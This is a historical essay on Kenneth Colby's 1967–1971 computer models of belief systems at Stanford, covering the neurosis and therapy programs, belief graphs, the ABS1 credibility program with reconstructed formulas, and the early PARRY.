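# Kenneth Colby's Computer Models of Belief Systems and Credibility in the Late 1960s

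## Why Colby tried to model a person's beliefs on a computer

Between 1967 and 1969, the American psychiatrist Kenneth Mark Colby and a small group at Stanford University wrote computer programs that stored a person's beliefs, searched them, and judged how credible a new statement and its source were. One program collected beliefs through typed conversation and stored them as a network of linked points. Another, ABS1, judged the credibility of both statements and the people who typed them. These programs preceded PARRY, the much better-known simulated paranoid patient that Colby's group described in 1971, and addressed the more general problem of how a belief system, sane or not, incorporates new information.

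Colby worked in psychoanalysis before he turned to computers. In a note for a publisher, Colby (1974) wrote that he was born in Naugatuck, Connecticut, in 1920 and earned his medical degree at Yale. He became a clinical associate at the San Francisco Psychoanalytic Institute in 1951, and by 1958 he had published a book called *A Skeptical Psychoanalyst*. After a fellowship in 1961–62 at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), he joined the university's computer science department, where the National Institute of Mental Health paid for his research. In 1968 his group became affiliated with the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Project but kept its separate funding.

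Colby distrusted the evidence behind psychoanalysis. In a 1983 book, he complained that analysts' reports of treatment mix fact and invention so thoroughly that nobody can tell them apart. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971) also objected, in *Artificial Paranoia*, that most accounts of paranoia were too vague for anyone to decide which observations would count for or against them. A program avoids this vagueness because someone must spell out every step before it will run, and an observer can then compare its replies with a person's. Both statements came after the belief models, so they are only retrospective evidence of Colby's motive, though the title of his 1958 book suggests that his doubts were older.

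### What Colby counted as a belief

Colby uses the word "belief" more broadly than most people do. He calls a representation of a situation a conceptualization, and defines a belief as an attitude of acceptance, rejection or uncertainty towards the truth of a conceptualization. For example, "The landlord is about to raise the rent" is a conceptualization that a tenant may accept, reject or be unsure about. Each of these attitudes is a belief under Colby's definition, so a tenant who has considered the matter and has no idea still has a belief about it.

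The tenant also thinks that the landlord has just paid for a new roof, and that the landlord's brother, who says the rent won't change, is a liar. Both beliefs affect what the tenant concludes about the rent. In the 1971 definition, a belief system is a set of beliefs that interact in this way to determine whether a given conceptualization is accepted as true.

Colby's model does not require a person's beliefs to be correct. Colby and colleagues defined a delusion as a belief that its holder accepts and other people reject as false, though they admitted that this was a poor measure, since "what is true to me may be a delusion to you". The definition is practical for a programmer because the program needs a record of what the person accepts and some rules for how accepting one belief affects another, but no store of facts about the world to check those beliefs against.

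### The neurotic program and the typed therapist

Colby had already tried such rules. His papers listed on CASBS's *Kenneth Colby* page include two from 1964: "Programming a computer model of neurosis", written with John P. Gilbert, and "Experimental Treatment of Neurotic Computer Programs". The model stored beliefs as short sentences, each with a number for its emotional charge, and searched for beliefs that clashed, such as hatred of one's father and the conviction that one ought to love him. When the clash was severe, the program rewrote the belief before expressing it, using an operation borrowed from the defence mechanisms of psychoanalysis. Projection, for example, turns "I hate father" into "father hates me".

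The neurosis program already contained a theory that beliefs change when conflict distorts them. But Colby took the program's operations from psychoanalytic doctrine, so running it was useful for finding out what the doctrine implied when written out in full, not for showing that people's beliefs change in that way.

The other line of work was a practical program to hold a therapeutic conversation with a patient at a keyboard. *A Computer Method of Psychotherapy*, a four-page "preliminary communication" by Colby, Watt and Gilbert, described it in a psychiatric journal in 1966. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, Colby argued that a patient in a state hospital might, with luck, see a therapist once a month, so an artificial therapist available at any time would be better, whatever its faults. A group at Massachusetts General Hospital was doing similar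 work.

### Abelson and Carroll's model of a right-winger

The closest thing to a working model of one person's beliefs came from outside psychiatry. Robert Abelson, a psychologist at Yale, had been working on the problem with his students since the late 1950s. In 1965 he and J. Douglas Carroll published "Computer Simulation of Individual Belief Systems". Their program imitated the politics of someone they called only "a well-known right-winger". Abelson later confirmed that this was Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president in 1964.

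In *EP 4.3*, a chapter on the program's history, Wardrip-Fruin (2008) explains how it worked. Each belief was a pair: a concept, such as "Cuba", and a predicate, such as "subverts Latin America". A pair could become part of a longer one, as in "Russia controls Cuba's subversion of Latin America". Concepts and predicates also formed hierarchies. Adlai Stevenson and Earl Warren were instances of "liberals", who were instances of "left-wingers". Every element had a number for how much the believer liked or disliked it.

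A user typed in a claim and its source, for instance that Stevenson says Cuba threatens Latin America. To decide whether a claim was credible the program went through a fixed series of searches:

1. If the pair was already in memory, it was credible. If its opposite was in memory, it was incredible.
2. Otherwise the program looked downwards, at instances. For "liberals support anti-colonial policies" it looked at each liberal it knew and asked whether memory linked that person to any instance of supporting anti-colonial policies. "Stevenson opposes Portugal on Angola" would count. The claim passed if at least half of the known liberals had such a link.
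3. If that failed, the program could run the same search on the opposite claim, or look upwards, at the more abstract classes to which the concept and the predicate belonged, again with a threshold of one half for the concept.

The rule in the second step generalizes more readily over acts than over people. With four liberals in memory, the program needs evidence about two of them before it generalizes to liberals, but a single act by each is enough to stand for a whole class of acts. Abelson and a colleague named Gilson tested whether people reason this way by questioning experimental subjects. As predicted, the subjects generalized more readily over predicates than over concepts, though Abelson and Carroll conceded that the difference was not large. The result modestly supports one rule of the program, but the evidence came from people other than Goldwater.

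The program's response to a claim depended on both the source and whether the deed fit the actor. When a liked source reported that a good actor had done a good thing, the program expressed joy and stored the news. When it disliked the source, it tried to dismiss the claim. It also resisted when a liked source reported something that did not fit, such as a good actor doing harm. It could then deny the claim by searching memory for grounds to believe the opposite, or explain the deed away by concluding that somebody else controlled the actor, that the result was an accident, or that the deed would eventually lead to something more fitting. Abelson and Carroll illustrated the last explanation with a joke about their own work. "My simulation produced silly results" is painful to a believer who thinks well of the simulation, until the believer finds in memory the thought that silly results enrich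 one's understanding.

The first step of the credibility test accepted whatever was already in memory and rejected its opposite, so the test could never remove a belief. The program therefore modeled how a person adds and defends beliefs, but showed almost nothing about how he changes his mind.

The model impressed Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1966 program that answered typed remarks by picking out keywords and rephrasing the user's words. Wardrip-Fruin points out that Weizenbaum, in his paper on ELIZA, proposed a new version that would gradually build up a "belief structure" of the person talking to it and use this to detect contradictions and rationalizations. Weizenbaum named Abelson and Carroll's work as a step towards that goal, but he never built the new version.

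### Five questions in 1967

A year later, in *Computer simulation of change in personal belief systems*, Colby (1967) set out a similar programme as five questions with his answers. The abstract mentions neither the neurosis program nor the therapy program, so their influence on the paper is an inference, though an easy one. The new proposal needed beliefs that acted on each other, as in the neurosis program, and a live person at the keyboard, as in the therapy program.

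Colby held that models are not the same as theories. His group's account of PARRY four years later suggests what the distinction meant in practice. The theory consists of general statements, for example that a perceived threat raises fear. The model contains the theory, but also particulars that no theory supplies, such as that the simulated man is 28, works in a post office and has quarrelled with a bookmaker. Colby and his colleagues warned that the numbers governing the man's emotions were somewhat arbitrary and formed no part of the theory. The distinction matters when a model fails, because the fault may lie in the particulars and not in the theory, but it also means that a modeller can always blame the particulars to protect the theory.

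Colby's second question was whether a computer program can serve as a model of human belief systems, and he answered yes. Abelson and Carroll had arguably already shown this, if "serve as a model" means only that the program represents beliefs and lets them interact. Showing that much does not establish that any particular program is a good model.

Colby set out to simulate changes in belief, but of how humans change their minds he wrote, "We know little about it." A program that changes its beliefs needs rules for doing so, and if nobody knows the human rules, the programmer has to guess. Writing the guesses into a program at least makes it possible to find out that they are wrong. The best defence of this approach is the one Abelson and Carroll gave for their own work, that a simulation forces its makers to state their assumptions explicitly and then shows them vividly what follows.

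Colby's fourth question was how to corroborate a model of a person's belief system. His answer was to engage that person in repeated on-line dialogues. In 1967, "on-line" meant that the person typed at a terminal connected to a running computer and got replies during the session.

Colby's proposal is appealing because people are usually the best authorities on what they believe, and a person at the terminal can catch a sentence that the programmer has misread or a belief that is missing. Colby's disillusionment with psychoanalysis may also have played a part. A classical analyst could treat a patient's "no" as a sign of repression, which made the analyst's interpretation hard to refute, whereas in Colby's proposal a "no" counts as an ordinary denial.

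If the program repeats a belief that the person typed earlier, the person's agreement shows that the storage works. Agreement is much stronger evidence that the program has modeled the person's beliefs if the program derives a conclusion that the person never typed. But some conclusions are so bland that anyone would accept them. A stricter test would offer the same conclusions to other people, or offer the person conclusions drawn from somebody else's beliefs, and check whether people agree more often with conclusions drawn from their own beliefs.

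Some errors would remain even then. People go along with a suggestion to be agreeable or because it flatters them. They also have beliefs that they will not admit to a machine, or to themselves, and the neurosis program was built to represent these beliefs. A correct model of such a person would produce sentences that the person denies, and these would be counted as mistakes in the dialogue.

The word "change" raises a worse difficulty. Suppose the person rejects one of the model's statements in March and accepts it in April. The model may have been wrong in March, or the person may have changed his mind since, and it is hard to tell which without an independent account of how minds change. The dialogues themselves might have changed his mind. Colby's fifth question treats the computer as a possible agent of mental change, and it is hard to measure beliefs through a conversation that can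 alter them. After enough sessions, the model and the person might agree because the person's beliefs had moved toward the model's.

Agreement between a model's answers and a person's also doesn't show that both reached them in the same way, since two quite different procedures can give the same answers. Weizenbaum made this point in a mocking 1974 letter about Colby's later work on paranoia. He offered a program of a few lines that met every input with a blank, and said it responded as an autistic patient does, "that is, not at all". The comparison is unfair to a model that has to give specific answers to many different questions, because far fewer procedures can do that than can print nothing, but it does show why matching replies can't be the only evidence. In any case, Colby's group could not have used the 1967 test on PARRY, the paranoia model, because the patient it simulated, a post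 office clerk, was fictional and could not be questioned. They used psychiatrists as judges instead.

Colby's last question was whether it is dehumanizing to use a machine as an agent for mental change, and again he answered no. Weizenbaum, who had collaborated with Colby for a while according to the Computer History Museum, came to think the opposite. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that he had thought it essential for anyone helping another person with emotional troubles to share in that person's experience of them. No program could do that, and he opposed psychotherapy by machine while accepting that psychotherapy by people had its place. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes his demand that "a line dividing human and machine intelligence must be drawn". Colby replied that in hospitals the alternative to the program was often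 no therapist at all. In later years he added that a computer does not burn out, look down on its patients or try to sleep with them. The two men were partly answering different questions, as Weizenbaum was concerned with what therapy is and Colby with what a neglected patient can get. Colby's case is stronger for a patient who would otherwise wait a month, provided that the program does some good, and weaker if hospitals take it as a reason to hire nobody. In *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program*, a chapter from late in his career, Colby still introduced himself as "a psychiatrist interested in using computer programs to conduct psychotherapy".

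## Storing and searching one person's beliefs

Before a program could put its conclusions to a person at a terminal, as Colby proposed, it had to extract that person's beliefs from ordinary sentences and store them. Colby and the programmer Horace Enea described a way to do this in their 1967 paper *Heuristic Methods for Computer Understanding of Natural Language in Context-Restricted On-Line Dialogues*. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually works. A context-restricted dialogue keeps to one subject, so most words have only one likely meaning. In a conversation about family, for example, "father" almost always means a parent, not a priest.

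### Fifty shelves

The program handled a typed sentence in three steps:

1. It looked for key words, which selected a routine.
2. The routine split the sentence into parts according to a pattern.
3. An instruction called BELIEF copied a proposition from the sentence to one of the program's numbered stores, which Colby and Enea called shelves. Shelves 51 to 100 were for beliefs.

The program could then print the stored propositions as a list. Colby and Enea's example concerned a domineering father. In an invented conversation on the same theme, a woman types "My father is domineering", "My father chose my college" and "I never argue with my father". The word "father" might select a routine about parents, and a pattern such as "my father is" followed by anything would separate the father from what she says about him. The program could then list all three propositions about her father without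 needing a definition of "domineering".

The BELIEF instruction built up a record of what the person thought, a small step towards the "belief structure" that Weizenbaum had proposed for his program ELIZA. ELIZA could also save a remark and bring it up later, but only to keep the conversation going.

Patterns are a risky way to collect beliefs, because a small change in a sentence can reverse its meaning. "I used to think my father was domineering" contains nearly the same words as "I think my father is domineering", and a program with a loosely written pattern would store the same belief for both. Restricting the subject doesn't help, since people often say "used to", "unless" and "my sister says" when they talk about their families. The programmer can add a pattern for each case, but only after someone has noticed the mistake. The printed list was useful because the person could read it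 and object to such mistakes.

A correct list would still be a poor model of a belief system. In the invented example, the woman probably avoids arguments because her father is domineering, but nothing in the list connects the two beliefs. A program could compare every pair of beliefs, since fifty beliefs make only 1,225 pairs, but it would have no basis for deciding which ones are related. These two sentences share the word "father", but so do hundreds of unrelated sentences.

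The list also lacks general knowledge. Suppose the woman adds, "My father always lets me make up my own mind." Any listener would notice the conflict with what she said before, because they know that domineering people don't let others decide for themselves. A program that looks only for the same words with a "not" inserted would miss it. She probably won't type the missing knowledge herself, since people rarely state what they assume everybody knows.

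### From a list to a graph

The next paper, *A Directed Graph Representation for Computer Simulation of Belief Systems* (Tesler, Enea and Colby, 1968), addressed the missing connections by proposing to store beliefs as a directed graph, a set of points joined by one-way links. Lawrence Tesler, the first author, was a programmer in Colby's group who later became known for his work on cut-and-paste text editing at Xerox. The group considered the paper part of its research into how a system, "living or artificial", judges new information by the beliefs it already holds.

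The woman's beliefs can illustrate the general method, though Tesler and colleagues used their own notation. Each belief is a point, and a link runs from a reason to the belief it supports. One link runs from "My father chose my college" to "My father is domineering", and another runs from "My father is domineering" to "I never argue with my father". A program can find out why she never argues by following the links backwards, first to her belief that he is domineering and then to her belief that he chose her college. It can find what else depends on the belief about the college by following the links forwards.

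Following links forwards is especially useful for simulating change. Suppose the woman learns that her mother chose the college. With a flat list, a program could delete the belief this contradicts, but the other two would stay unchanged. With the graph, the program can also find the beliefs that depended on the deleted one and reconsider them. It may well keep them, because she has other reasons to think her father domineering.

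The direction of the links matters because a link without one would make the inference equally strong both ways. Her father's choice of her college is evidence that he is domineering, but his being domineering is only weak evidence that he chose the college, since he might have bullied her about something else.

This small graph is incomplete, because choosing a daughter's college shows that a man is domineering only if one also believes that parents should leave such choices to their children. That general belief can have its own point and link, but the two reasons support the conclusion only together. If the woman gives up the general belief, the college story no longer supports the conclusion, but its link remains in the graph. One solution is to add a point for the whole argument, with both reasons leading into it and one link leading out to the conclusion. The program can then require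 both reasons before it follows the link to the conclusion.

Programs used networks before 1968. Abelson and Carroll's program had hierarchies, and in 1966 M. Ross Quillian had stored the meanings of words as a network. Quillian's program compared two words by searching outward from each until the paths met. Searching for reasons is harder, because two ideas, such as "father" and "mother", can be closely connected without either being a reason to believe the other.

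### What a search has to decide

A graph only stores beliefs. To judge a new proposition, a program must search the graph for relevant beliefs and reach a verdict from them. The first difficulty is the size of the search. If every belief has three reasons and each of those has three more, a search four steps deep visits 120 points, and a fifth step adds another 243. The programmer has to limit the search, and the limit can change the verdict. If a person's best reason for a belief lies five steps away, a program that stops after four will miss it and judge the person unreasonable.

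Beliefs can also support each other in a loop. A man thinks that his boss dislikes him because the boss ignores his reports. Asked why he thinks the boss is ignoring them and isn't just busy, he answers that the boss dislikes him. A program that follows these links backwards will never stop unless it marks the beliefs it has already visited. A simulation of the man should probably keep the loop, because he does reason that way and it may explain why he is so hard to persuade. A logician would remove it, on the grounds that neither belief supports the other.

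Counting reasons can also mislead. If an aunt and a cousin both tell the woman that her father chose the college, she seems to have two reasons to believe it, but she has only one if the cousin heard it from the aunt. A program can detect this only if it stores where each belief came from as well as which other beliefs it supports.

### The experiments of 1969

In May 1969 the group reported on an actual search, in Colby, Tesler and Enea (1969), *Experiments with a Search Algorithm for the Data Base of a Human Belief System*. The model was meant to judge credibility, and its data came from a human being. The six-page paper appears under "Psychological Modeling" in IJCAI's *Proceedings of the First International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1969), directly after one by Abelson and Carol Reich. *Artificial Intelligence Memos* (1980), Stanford's list of its laboratory reports,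 also includes a 28-page version from August 1969, with "Belief Structure" instead of "Belief System" in the title.

The abstract begins with the problems of collecting data about what people believe, and the invented conversation about the father suggests why. People have far more beliefs than anyone can type, and the beliefs they rely on most may be too obvious to mention. An interviewer can ask about them, but then the interviewer's questions partly determine what goes into the model.

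Colby and colleagues then had to paraphrase the beliefs from natural language into MLISP expressions. David Canfield Smith, another member of the group, had written MLISP as a more readable version of the programming language LISP, whose programs are full of nested parentheses. MLISP let a programmer leave out many of the parentheses and use more familiar keywords, then translated the program into ordinary LISP.

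Paraphrasing by someone who understands the sentence avoids some of the mistakes that patterns produce, but it makes the data partly the paraphraser's work. Suppose the woman says that her father "could be a bit much". The paraphraser has to decide whether this is the same belief as "My father is domineering". If the two get different expressions, a search that starts from one may never find the other, but giving them the same expression puts a stronger statement in the model than she made. If she later rejects the program's verdict, the fault may lie in the search or in the paraphrase, and the verdict alone isn't enough to tell which.

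Tesler was also working on a way for a computer to do this step. At the same conference, he and Roger Schank, a linguist on Colby's project, presented a "conceptual parser", a program that turned a sentence into a structure of concepts. Schank's theory used the system's stored knowledge of the world to restrict the possible structures, so the parser could reject a reading that was grammatical but made no sense. This was one way to supply some of the general knowledge that the 1967 program lacked. The group hoped that a program with such a parser could base its questions on what the person had already told it, instead of using a fixed set. By January 1970, Schank, Tesler and Sylvia Weber had a new version, Spinoza II, which relied on rules about concepts rather than the rules of grammar used by earlier parsers.

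Colby and colleagues wrote in the abstract that they had "described, discussed and criticized" their experiments with one search algorithm. The abstract does not identify the person whose beliefs they used, or state how many beliefs there were or how often the program's verdicts matched that person's own. It is therefore evidence that the group ran a search over human data and saw faults in the search, but not that the model judged propositions as the person would have.

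A rate of agreement could be misleading. If someone accepts eighty out of a hundred test propositions, a program that accepts everything will match that person's answers eighty times. A useful search has to do better than that and, above all, identify the propositions the person rejects.

Enea co-wrote all three papers. He had been writing about LISP at Stanford since 1963, when he produced a two-page memo on a clock function. He continued the belief work after these experiments, and Forsythe and Miller (1970) listed him among the investigators on Colby's project in *Research in the Computer Science Department and Selected Other Research in Computing*. By then the project's long-range goal was to develop better theories and models of "psychopathological processes", a narrower subject than the general question about credibility that the group had been asking a year before.

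The group had meanwhile concluded that people were awkward subjects for this kind of research, because too many relevant variables were hard to control. An experimenter can remove a belief from an artificial belief system, see what the system concludes, and then put the belief back, which can't be done with a woman's beliefs about her father. The experimenter can also change how far the system trusts a particular person. Colby and Smith (1969) presented such a system, ABS1, in *Dialogues Between Humans and an Artificial Belief System*, at the same conference as the search experiments. Since the two projects overlapped, ABS1 was probably not just a response to the faults of the search. ABS1 started with beliefs from a source that it trusted highly, and then decided how much to believe of what other people typed.

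## How a program decided what and whom to believe

ABS1 stands for "artificial belief system, version one". Colby and Smith presented it as an invented system for studying credibility, not as a simulation of a human belief system. The test Colby had proposed in 1967 didn't apply to it, because there was no person whose agreement could confirm the model. Here the experimenters used conversation to see what ABS1 accepted, what it rejected and whom it treated as credible.

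### Talking, asking and thinking

In the first phase, Talktime, an informant could type statements, rules and questions. A statement attributes something to someone, as in "Harold is a banker". A rule has the form "x is A implies x is B", as in "x is a banker implies x is rich". Colby and Smith called these expectancy rules because they describe what a person expects rather than what logic requires, so a banker can be poor without contradicting the rule.

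In the second phase, Questiontime, the program asked the informant for rules. This helped to draw out beliefs that seem too obvious to mention, such as that bankers are rich, which an informant might never think to type but could easily supply when asked. The informant still had to do the generalizing. *Project Technical Report* (McCarthy, Samuel and colleagues, 1971), a survey of research at Stanford's AI laboratory, described "inductive inference by intelligent machines", which includes forming general rules from particular cases, as a crucial problem in the field.

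The program drew its conclusions and assigned credibilities in the third phase, Thinktime. A new statement could affect many old beliefs, and because this phase was separate from the conversation, the informant didn't have to wait while the program worked through them. The separation also meant that ABS1 could accept a remark during Talktime and reject it later.

### Following a rule in both directions

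As an invented example, suppose ABS1 has two rules, "x is a banker implies x is rich" and "x is rich implies x is a Republican". If an informant types "Harold is a banker", the program works forwards to infer that Harold is rich and then that he is a Republican.

If the informant types "Edna is a Republican", the program can work backwards and suppose that Edna is rich, which would explain her politics, and then that she is a banker, which would explain her money. Both conclusions are much weaker than the ones about Harold, because the rules cover what to expect of bankers and rich people but not how many other people are Republicans.

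In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 9 of the 10 bankers are rich. The town has 100 rich people, 70 of them Republicans, and 500 Republicans in total. Someone who learns that Harold is a banker can be 90% confident that he is rich. Someone who learns that Edna is a Republican can be only 14% confident that she is rich, and at most 2% confident that she is a banker, because no more than 10 of the 500 Republicans can be bankers.

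Backward reasoning still provides some evidence. The chance that Edna was rich was 10% before anyone mentioned her politics, so the news raised it a little. A program that ignored backward conclusions would lose this evidence, while one that treated them like forward conclusions would soon mistake too many people in town for bankers.

Forward conclusions can also be wrong. Colby and Smith used the name "Ian Smith" to show how valid reasoning from a bad rule leads to a false conclusion. The best-known Ian Smith in 1969 was the white prime minister of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, so a version of the example might be that an informant types "Ian Smith is a Rhodesian" and "x is a Rhodesian implies x is black", and ABS1 concludes that Ian Smith is black. The conclusion is false even though the rule holds for more than nine Rhodesians in ten.

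A second informant can then type that Ian Smith is white, contradicting the program's conclusion. It is harder to decide what was at fault. Lowering only the credibility of the conclusion would leave the rule to produce the same mistake about the next white Rhodesian, while discarding the rule would lose a good guess about nearly everyone else in the country. The program might also lower its trust in the informant who supplied the rule, although an expectancy rule was never supposed to hold without exception.

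### Turning reasons and sources into one number

ABS1 judged a proposition by its foundation, consistency and preliminary credibility. Foundation is the weighted average credibility of the program's existing beliefs that imply the proposition or its negation. For "Harold is rich", these could include a belief that he is a banker, which supports the proposition, or that he is a monk, which counts against it. Consistency depends on whether the program's other beliefs agree with what the proposition implies. If rich people drive expensive cars, a belief that Harold drives one raises the consistency of "Harold is rich", and a belief that he takes the bus lowers it. Preliminary credibility is the proposition's credibility before the program weighs these other beliefs, and presumably depends on who stated it.

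Colby and Smith started with two weights, ALPHA at 0.2 and W at 0.8, which made foundation count four times as much as consistency. The following equation is a reconstruction from these definitions and weights, and the original may have had a different form:

credibility = ALPHA × preliminary credibility + (1 − ALPHA) × [W × foundation + (1 − W) × consistency]

The numerical examples are also reconstructions. They assume a scale from −1 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete acceptance), with 0 as neutral. Suppose a newcomer with a trust of 0.5 types "Harold is rich", so the proposition's preliminary credibility is 0.5. ABS1 stores a near-certain belief that Harold is a banker, so foundation is 0.9. It also stores good evidence that he doesn't drive an expensive car, so consistency is −0.6. The part in brackets comes to 0.60 and the final credibility is 0.58. ABS1 therefore accepts that Harold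 is rich despite the negative consistency.

If foundation is −0.6 and consistency is 0.9, the result is −0.14 and ABS1 rejects the proposition. Because foundation has more weight than consistency, a claim with good reasons behind it can survive an awkward consequence, and good consequences do little to help one with bad reasons.

Favoring foundation over consistency makes sense because backward reasoning is weak. Harold's expensive car is evidence that he is rich only in the way that Edna's politics are evidence that she is. But a single low weight for consistency doesn't distinguish an expectation that comes true from one that fails. Nearly every banker owns a suit, but so do many other people. Finding a suit in Harold's wardrobe is therefore weak evidence that he is a banker, while learning that he has never owned one is strong evidence that he isn't. A fixed weight of 0.2 must be too high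 for the first case or too low for the second.

Foundation and consistency also count a single rule twice. The belief that Harold is a banker supports, through foundation, the belief that he is rich, which in turn supports the first belief through consistency. The two beliefs support each other, like the man's two beliefs about his boss. A program can limit the effect by calculating everything from the credibilities at the start of Thinktime, but the two beliefs could still strengthen each other over several sessions without new evidence.

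Adding the quantities together also hides where a belief's credibility came from. A final value of 0.5 could belong to a trusted person's unsupported remark or to a stranger's remark that fits all the other beliefs in ABS1. In *Toward a Graph-Theoretic Model of Belief*, Nikooroo (2025) records trust and fit separately. Each belief in Nikooroo's directed graph has two numbers between 0 and 1: "credibility", for trust in its source, and "confidence", for the support it gets from other beliefs. In an example about Covid-19 vaccines, the belief that data availability is limited has a credibility of 0.30 and a confidence of 0.65, so it comes from a doubtful source but fits well with the rest. However, someone has to supply both numbers, and the model deliberately has no procedure for changing them, whereas ABS1 was built to study change. Nikooroo doesn't cite Colby, so the resemblance isn't evidence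 of influence.

### Trusting Colby like a parent

ABS1 also assigned credibility to its informants. It gave one of them, KMC (Kenneth Mark Colby), full credibility from the start, which Colby and Smith compared to a child's trust in a parent. Every new informant started with a credibility of 0.5.

A trusted first source is hard to avoid. If ABS1 began with no beliefs and two strangers contradicted each other, it could choose between them only by the order in which they spoke. Beliefs from a trusted source give the program something to compare with what strangers tell it. But it then rates strangers by how well they agree with Colby, so it cannot distinguish a newcomer who corrects one of his mistakes from one who is lying.

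The program gave greater weight to recent statements. This is sensible when facts change, for example if Harold has retired from the bank, and it lets an informant retract a statement. But two people could tell ABS1 the same things in a different order and leave it with different beliefs, although nothing in the evidence favours either order.

After Thinktime, no neutral beliefs remained. This was a restriction, because Colby's own definition of belief includes uncertainty. Forcing the program to take a side on every proposition makes its behaviour easier to observe, but it also turns very small differences into disagreements. Two copies of the program with almost identical evidence could reach opposite conclusions, and each would then use its conclusion as a reason for further ones.

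The rule matters most when a stranger makes a claim about something on which ABS1 has no information. On the scale used above, a trust of 0.5 is halfway to complete trust, so the program would mildly accept the claim. If the original scale ran from 0 to 1 with 0.5 as its neutral point, the claim would start out neutral, and whatever method the program used to remove neutral beliefs would determine whether it accepted or doubted such claims.

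Finally, ABS1 treated "self" as one more informant. This was a simple way to handle the program's own conclusions, because they went through the same procedure as anyone else's statements and did not have to be assumed true. But "self" isn't an independent source. Suppose Colby types that Harold is a banker and that bankers are rich, and ABS1 infers that Harold is rich. If Colby then types "Harold is rich", the proposition appears to have two sources, though both go back to Colby, as the cousin's story went back to the aunt. And if ABS1 later lowers Colby's credibility, the conclusions it drew from his statements will remain, attributed to "self", unless it has kept a record of how it reached them.

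### A newcomer contradicts Colby

These choices together determine what a newcomer can achieve. Suppose Colby has typed "Harold is rich", and ABS1 has other beliefs that strongly support this, so foundation and consistency are both 0.9. A newcomer then types "Harold is not rich".

Calculating the preliminary credibility also requires assuming that ABS1 averages the two statements, counting Colby's as 1 and the newcomer's denial as −0.5, and gives the newer one extra weight. The equation above treats ALPHA as the weight of preliminary credibility, but judging by its name alone, it could instead be the weight of the supporting beliefs, which would then get 0.2 and leave 0.8 for preliminary credibility. The table gives the reconstructed credibility of "Harold is rich" under both readings.

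| Weight of the newcomer's statement compared with Colby's | Preliminary credibility | Final credibility if preliminary credibility counts for 0.2 | Final credibility if it counts for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Twice as much | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Five times as much | −0.25 | 0.67 | −0.02 |

In the third column, the newer statement can't overturn the claim. Even if the older statement counted for nothing, the final credibility would be 0.62, because Colby's other beliefs would still support the claim. In the last column, the newer statement does overturn it, but only when a recent statement counts for about four and a half times as much as an old one. If 0.5 is the neutral point of a scale from 0 to 1, the denial carries no information, so it can dilute Colby's statement but never outweigh it.

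The newcomer has a better chance of being believed about an isolated fact. If no rules connect Harold's birthplace to anything else, ABS1 weighs only the two statements, and the newcomer's prevails if recency more than doubles its weight. Three newcomers who agree could outweigh Colby even without a recency effect. On these assumptions, ABS1 would give up its unconnected beliefs first and keep its well-connected ones longest, much as people accept a correction about a date more readily than one about their religion. This resemblance comes from the arithmetic and would appear in almost any system that averages a claim with its supporting beliefs.

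If ABS1 lowers its trust in people whose statements it rejects, then after a newcomer contradicts Colby, the newcomer's next remark may carry less weight than the first, even on a subject Colby has never mentioned. An informant who built up trust by agreeing with Colby on many small points before disagreeing would then do better than an honest one who started with the most important correction. Experiments would be needed to tell whether ABS1 behaved this way, since its equations might have weakened or strengthened the effect.

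### The report that was to follow

Those experiments had begun when Colby and Smith wrote their paper. Their abstract describes ABS1 as being "subjected to the experience of dialogues with other humans". They left their main question, whether and why the system changes, to a future report.

No sequel appears in Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Memos* up to early 1973. In March 1970 Colby and Smith wrote a memo with two colleagues about interviewing psychiatric patients by teletype, and in April the two wrote another about using a computer to help autistic children who didn't speak. The 1971 survey by McCarthy and colleagues lists 23 references for the belief-system project, including the ABS1 paper but not the promised report. Colby returned to the subject in a chapter on simulations of belief systems in a 1973 book he edited with Roger Schank. If he ever published an answer, it is most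 likely in that chapter.

By 1971 the group was modeling real people again. It had built two versions of a model of a psychotherapy patient and was writing programs to simulate two "normal individuals". McCarthy and colleagues report that an interviewer checked these models by asking the person to confirm or disconfirm the results of experiments on the model of his beliefs. This was close to the test that Colby had proposed in 1967, except that a human asked the questions. The group would have preferred a program, to avoid the interviewer's bias, but computers could not yet handle ordinary language well enough. The group had also built the artificial paranoia that became known as PARRY.

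## What PARRY took from the belief models

Colby and colleagues took their definition of belief for the first version of PARRY, in 1971, from the 1969 search paper, which they cited. They also described paranoid delusions as a network of beliefs in which other people intend harm. But the 1971 program had almost no means of reasoning from one belief to another. Its patient believed the Mafia was after him, and the program's main decision about that belief was when to express it.

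### The 1971 version

PARRY scanned each remark for key words in a fixed order. It looked first for a hint that the patient was mentally ill, then for a reference to the Mafia, then for a sensitive subject such as his looks or his family, and then for a "flare", a topic that could lead to his delusions, such as bookies or the police. Most replies came from a store of ready-made sentences.

The flares formed a directed graph of eight concepts, each pointing to another, along a path that ended at the Mafia. In one interview the patient described a bookie who had cheated him, and the interviewer asked whether the bookie had got even. The program couldn't interpret the question, so it followed the link from "bookies" to "gangsters" and replied that nobody has any power over gangsters. The answer makes sense coming from a man fixated on one subject, which is why the method suited a paranoid patient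 so well.

The links in PARRY's graph had a different purpose from those Tesler and colleagues had proposed for beliefs. A link from "bookies" to "gangsters" meant that gangsters were the next topic. It didn't mean that a belief about bookies was a reason for a belief about gangsters, so the program couldn't use the graph to work out what the patient should stop believing if the bookie turned out to be honest.

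Three numbers, each with a maximum of 20, stood for fear, anger and mistrust. A physical threat raised fear and an insult raised anger, in each case by a percentage of the distance left to 20. Either rise also increased mistrust:

new mistrust = old mistrust + 0.5 × rise × (20 − old mistrust)

Here "rise" is the percentage increase in fear or anger, written as a fraction. Colby and colleagues used the same symbol for an emotion and for its rise, but only this reading keeps mistrust on the scale. Suppose all three numbers are at 0 and an insult raises anger by 40%. Anger goes to 8 and mistrust to 4. Anger then falls by 1 after each harmless exchange and reaches 0 after eight. Mistrust falls by only 0.05 each time, so it is still 3.6 at that point. The insult also raises mistrust's minimum from 0 to 0.8, and mistrust would take 64 harmless exchanges after the insult to fall that far.

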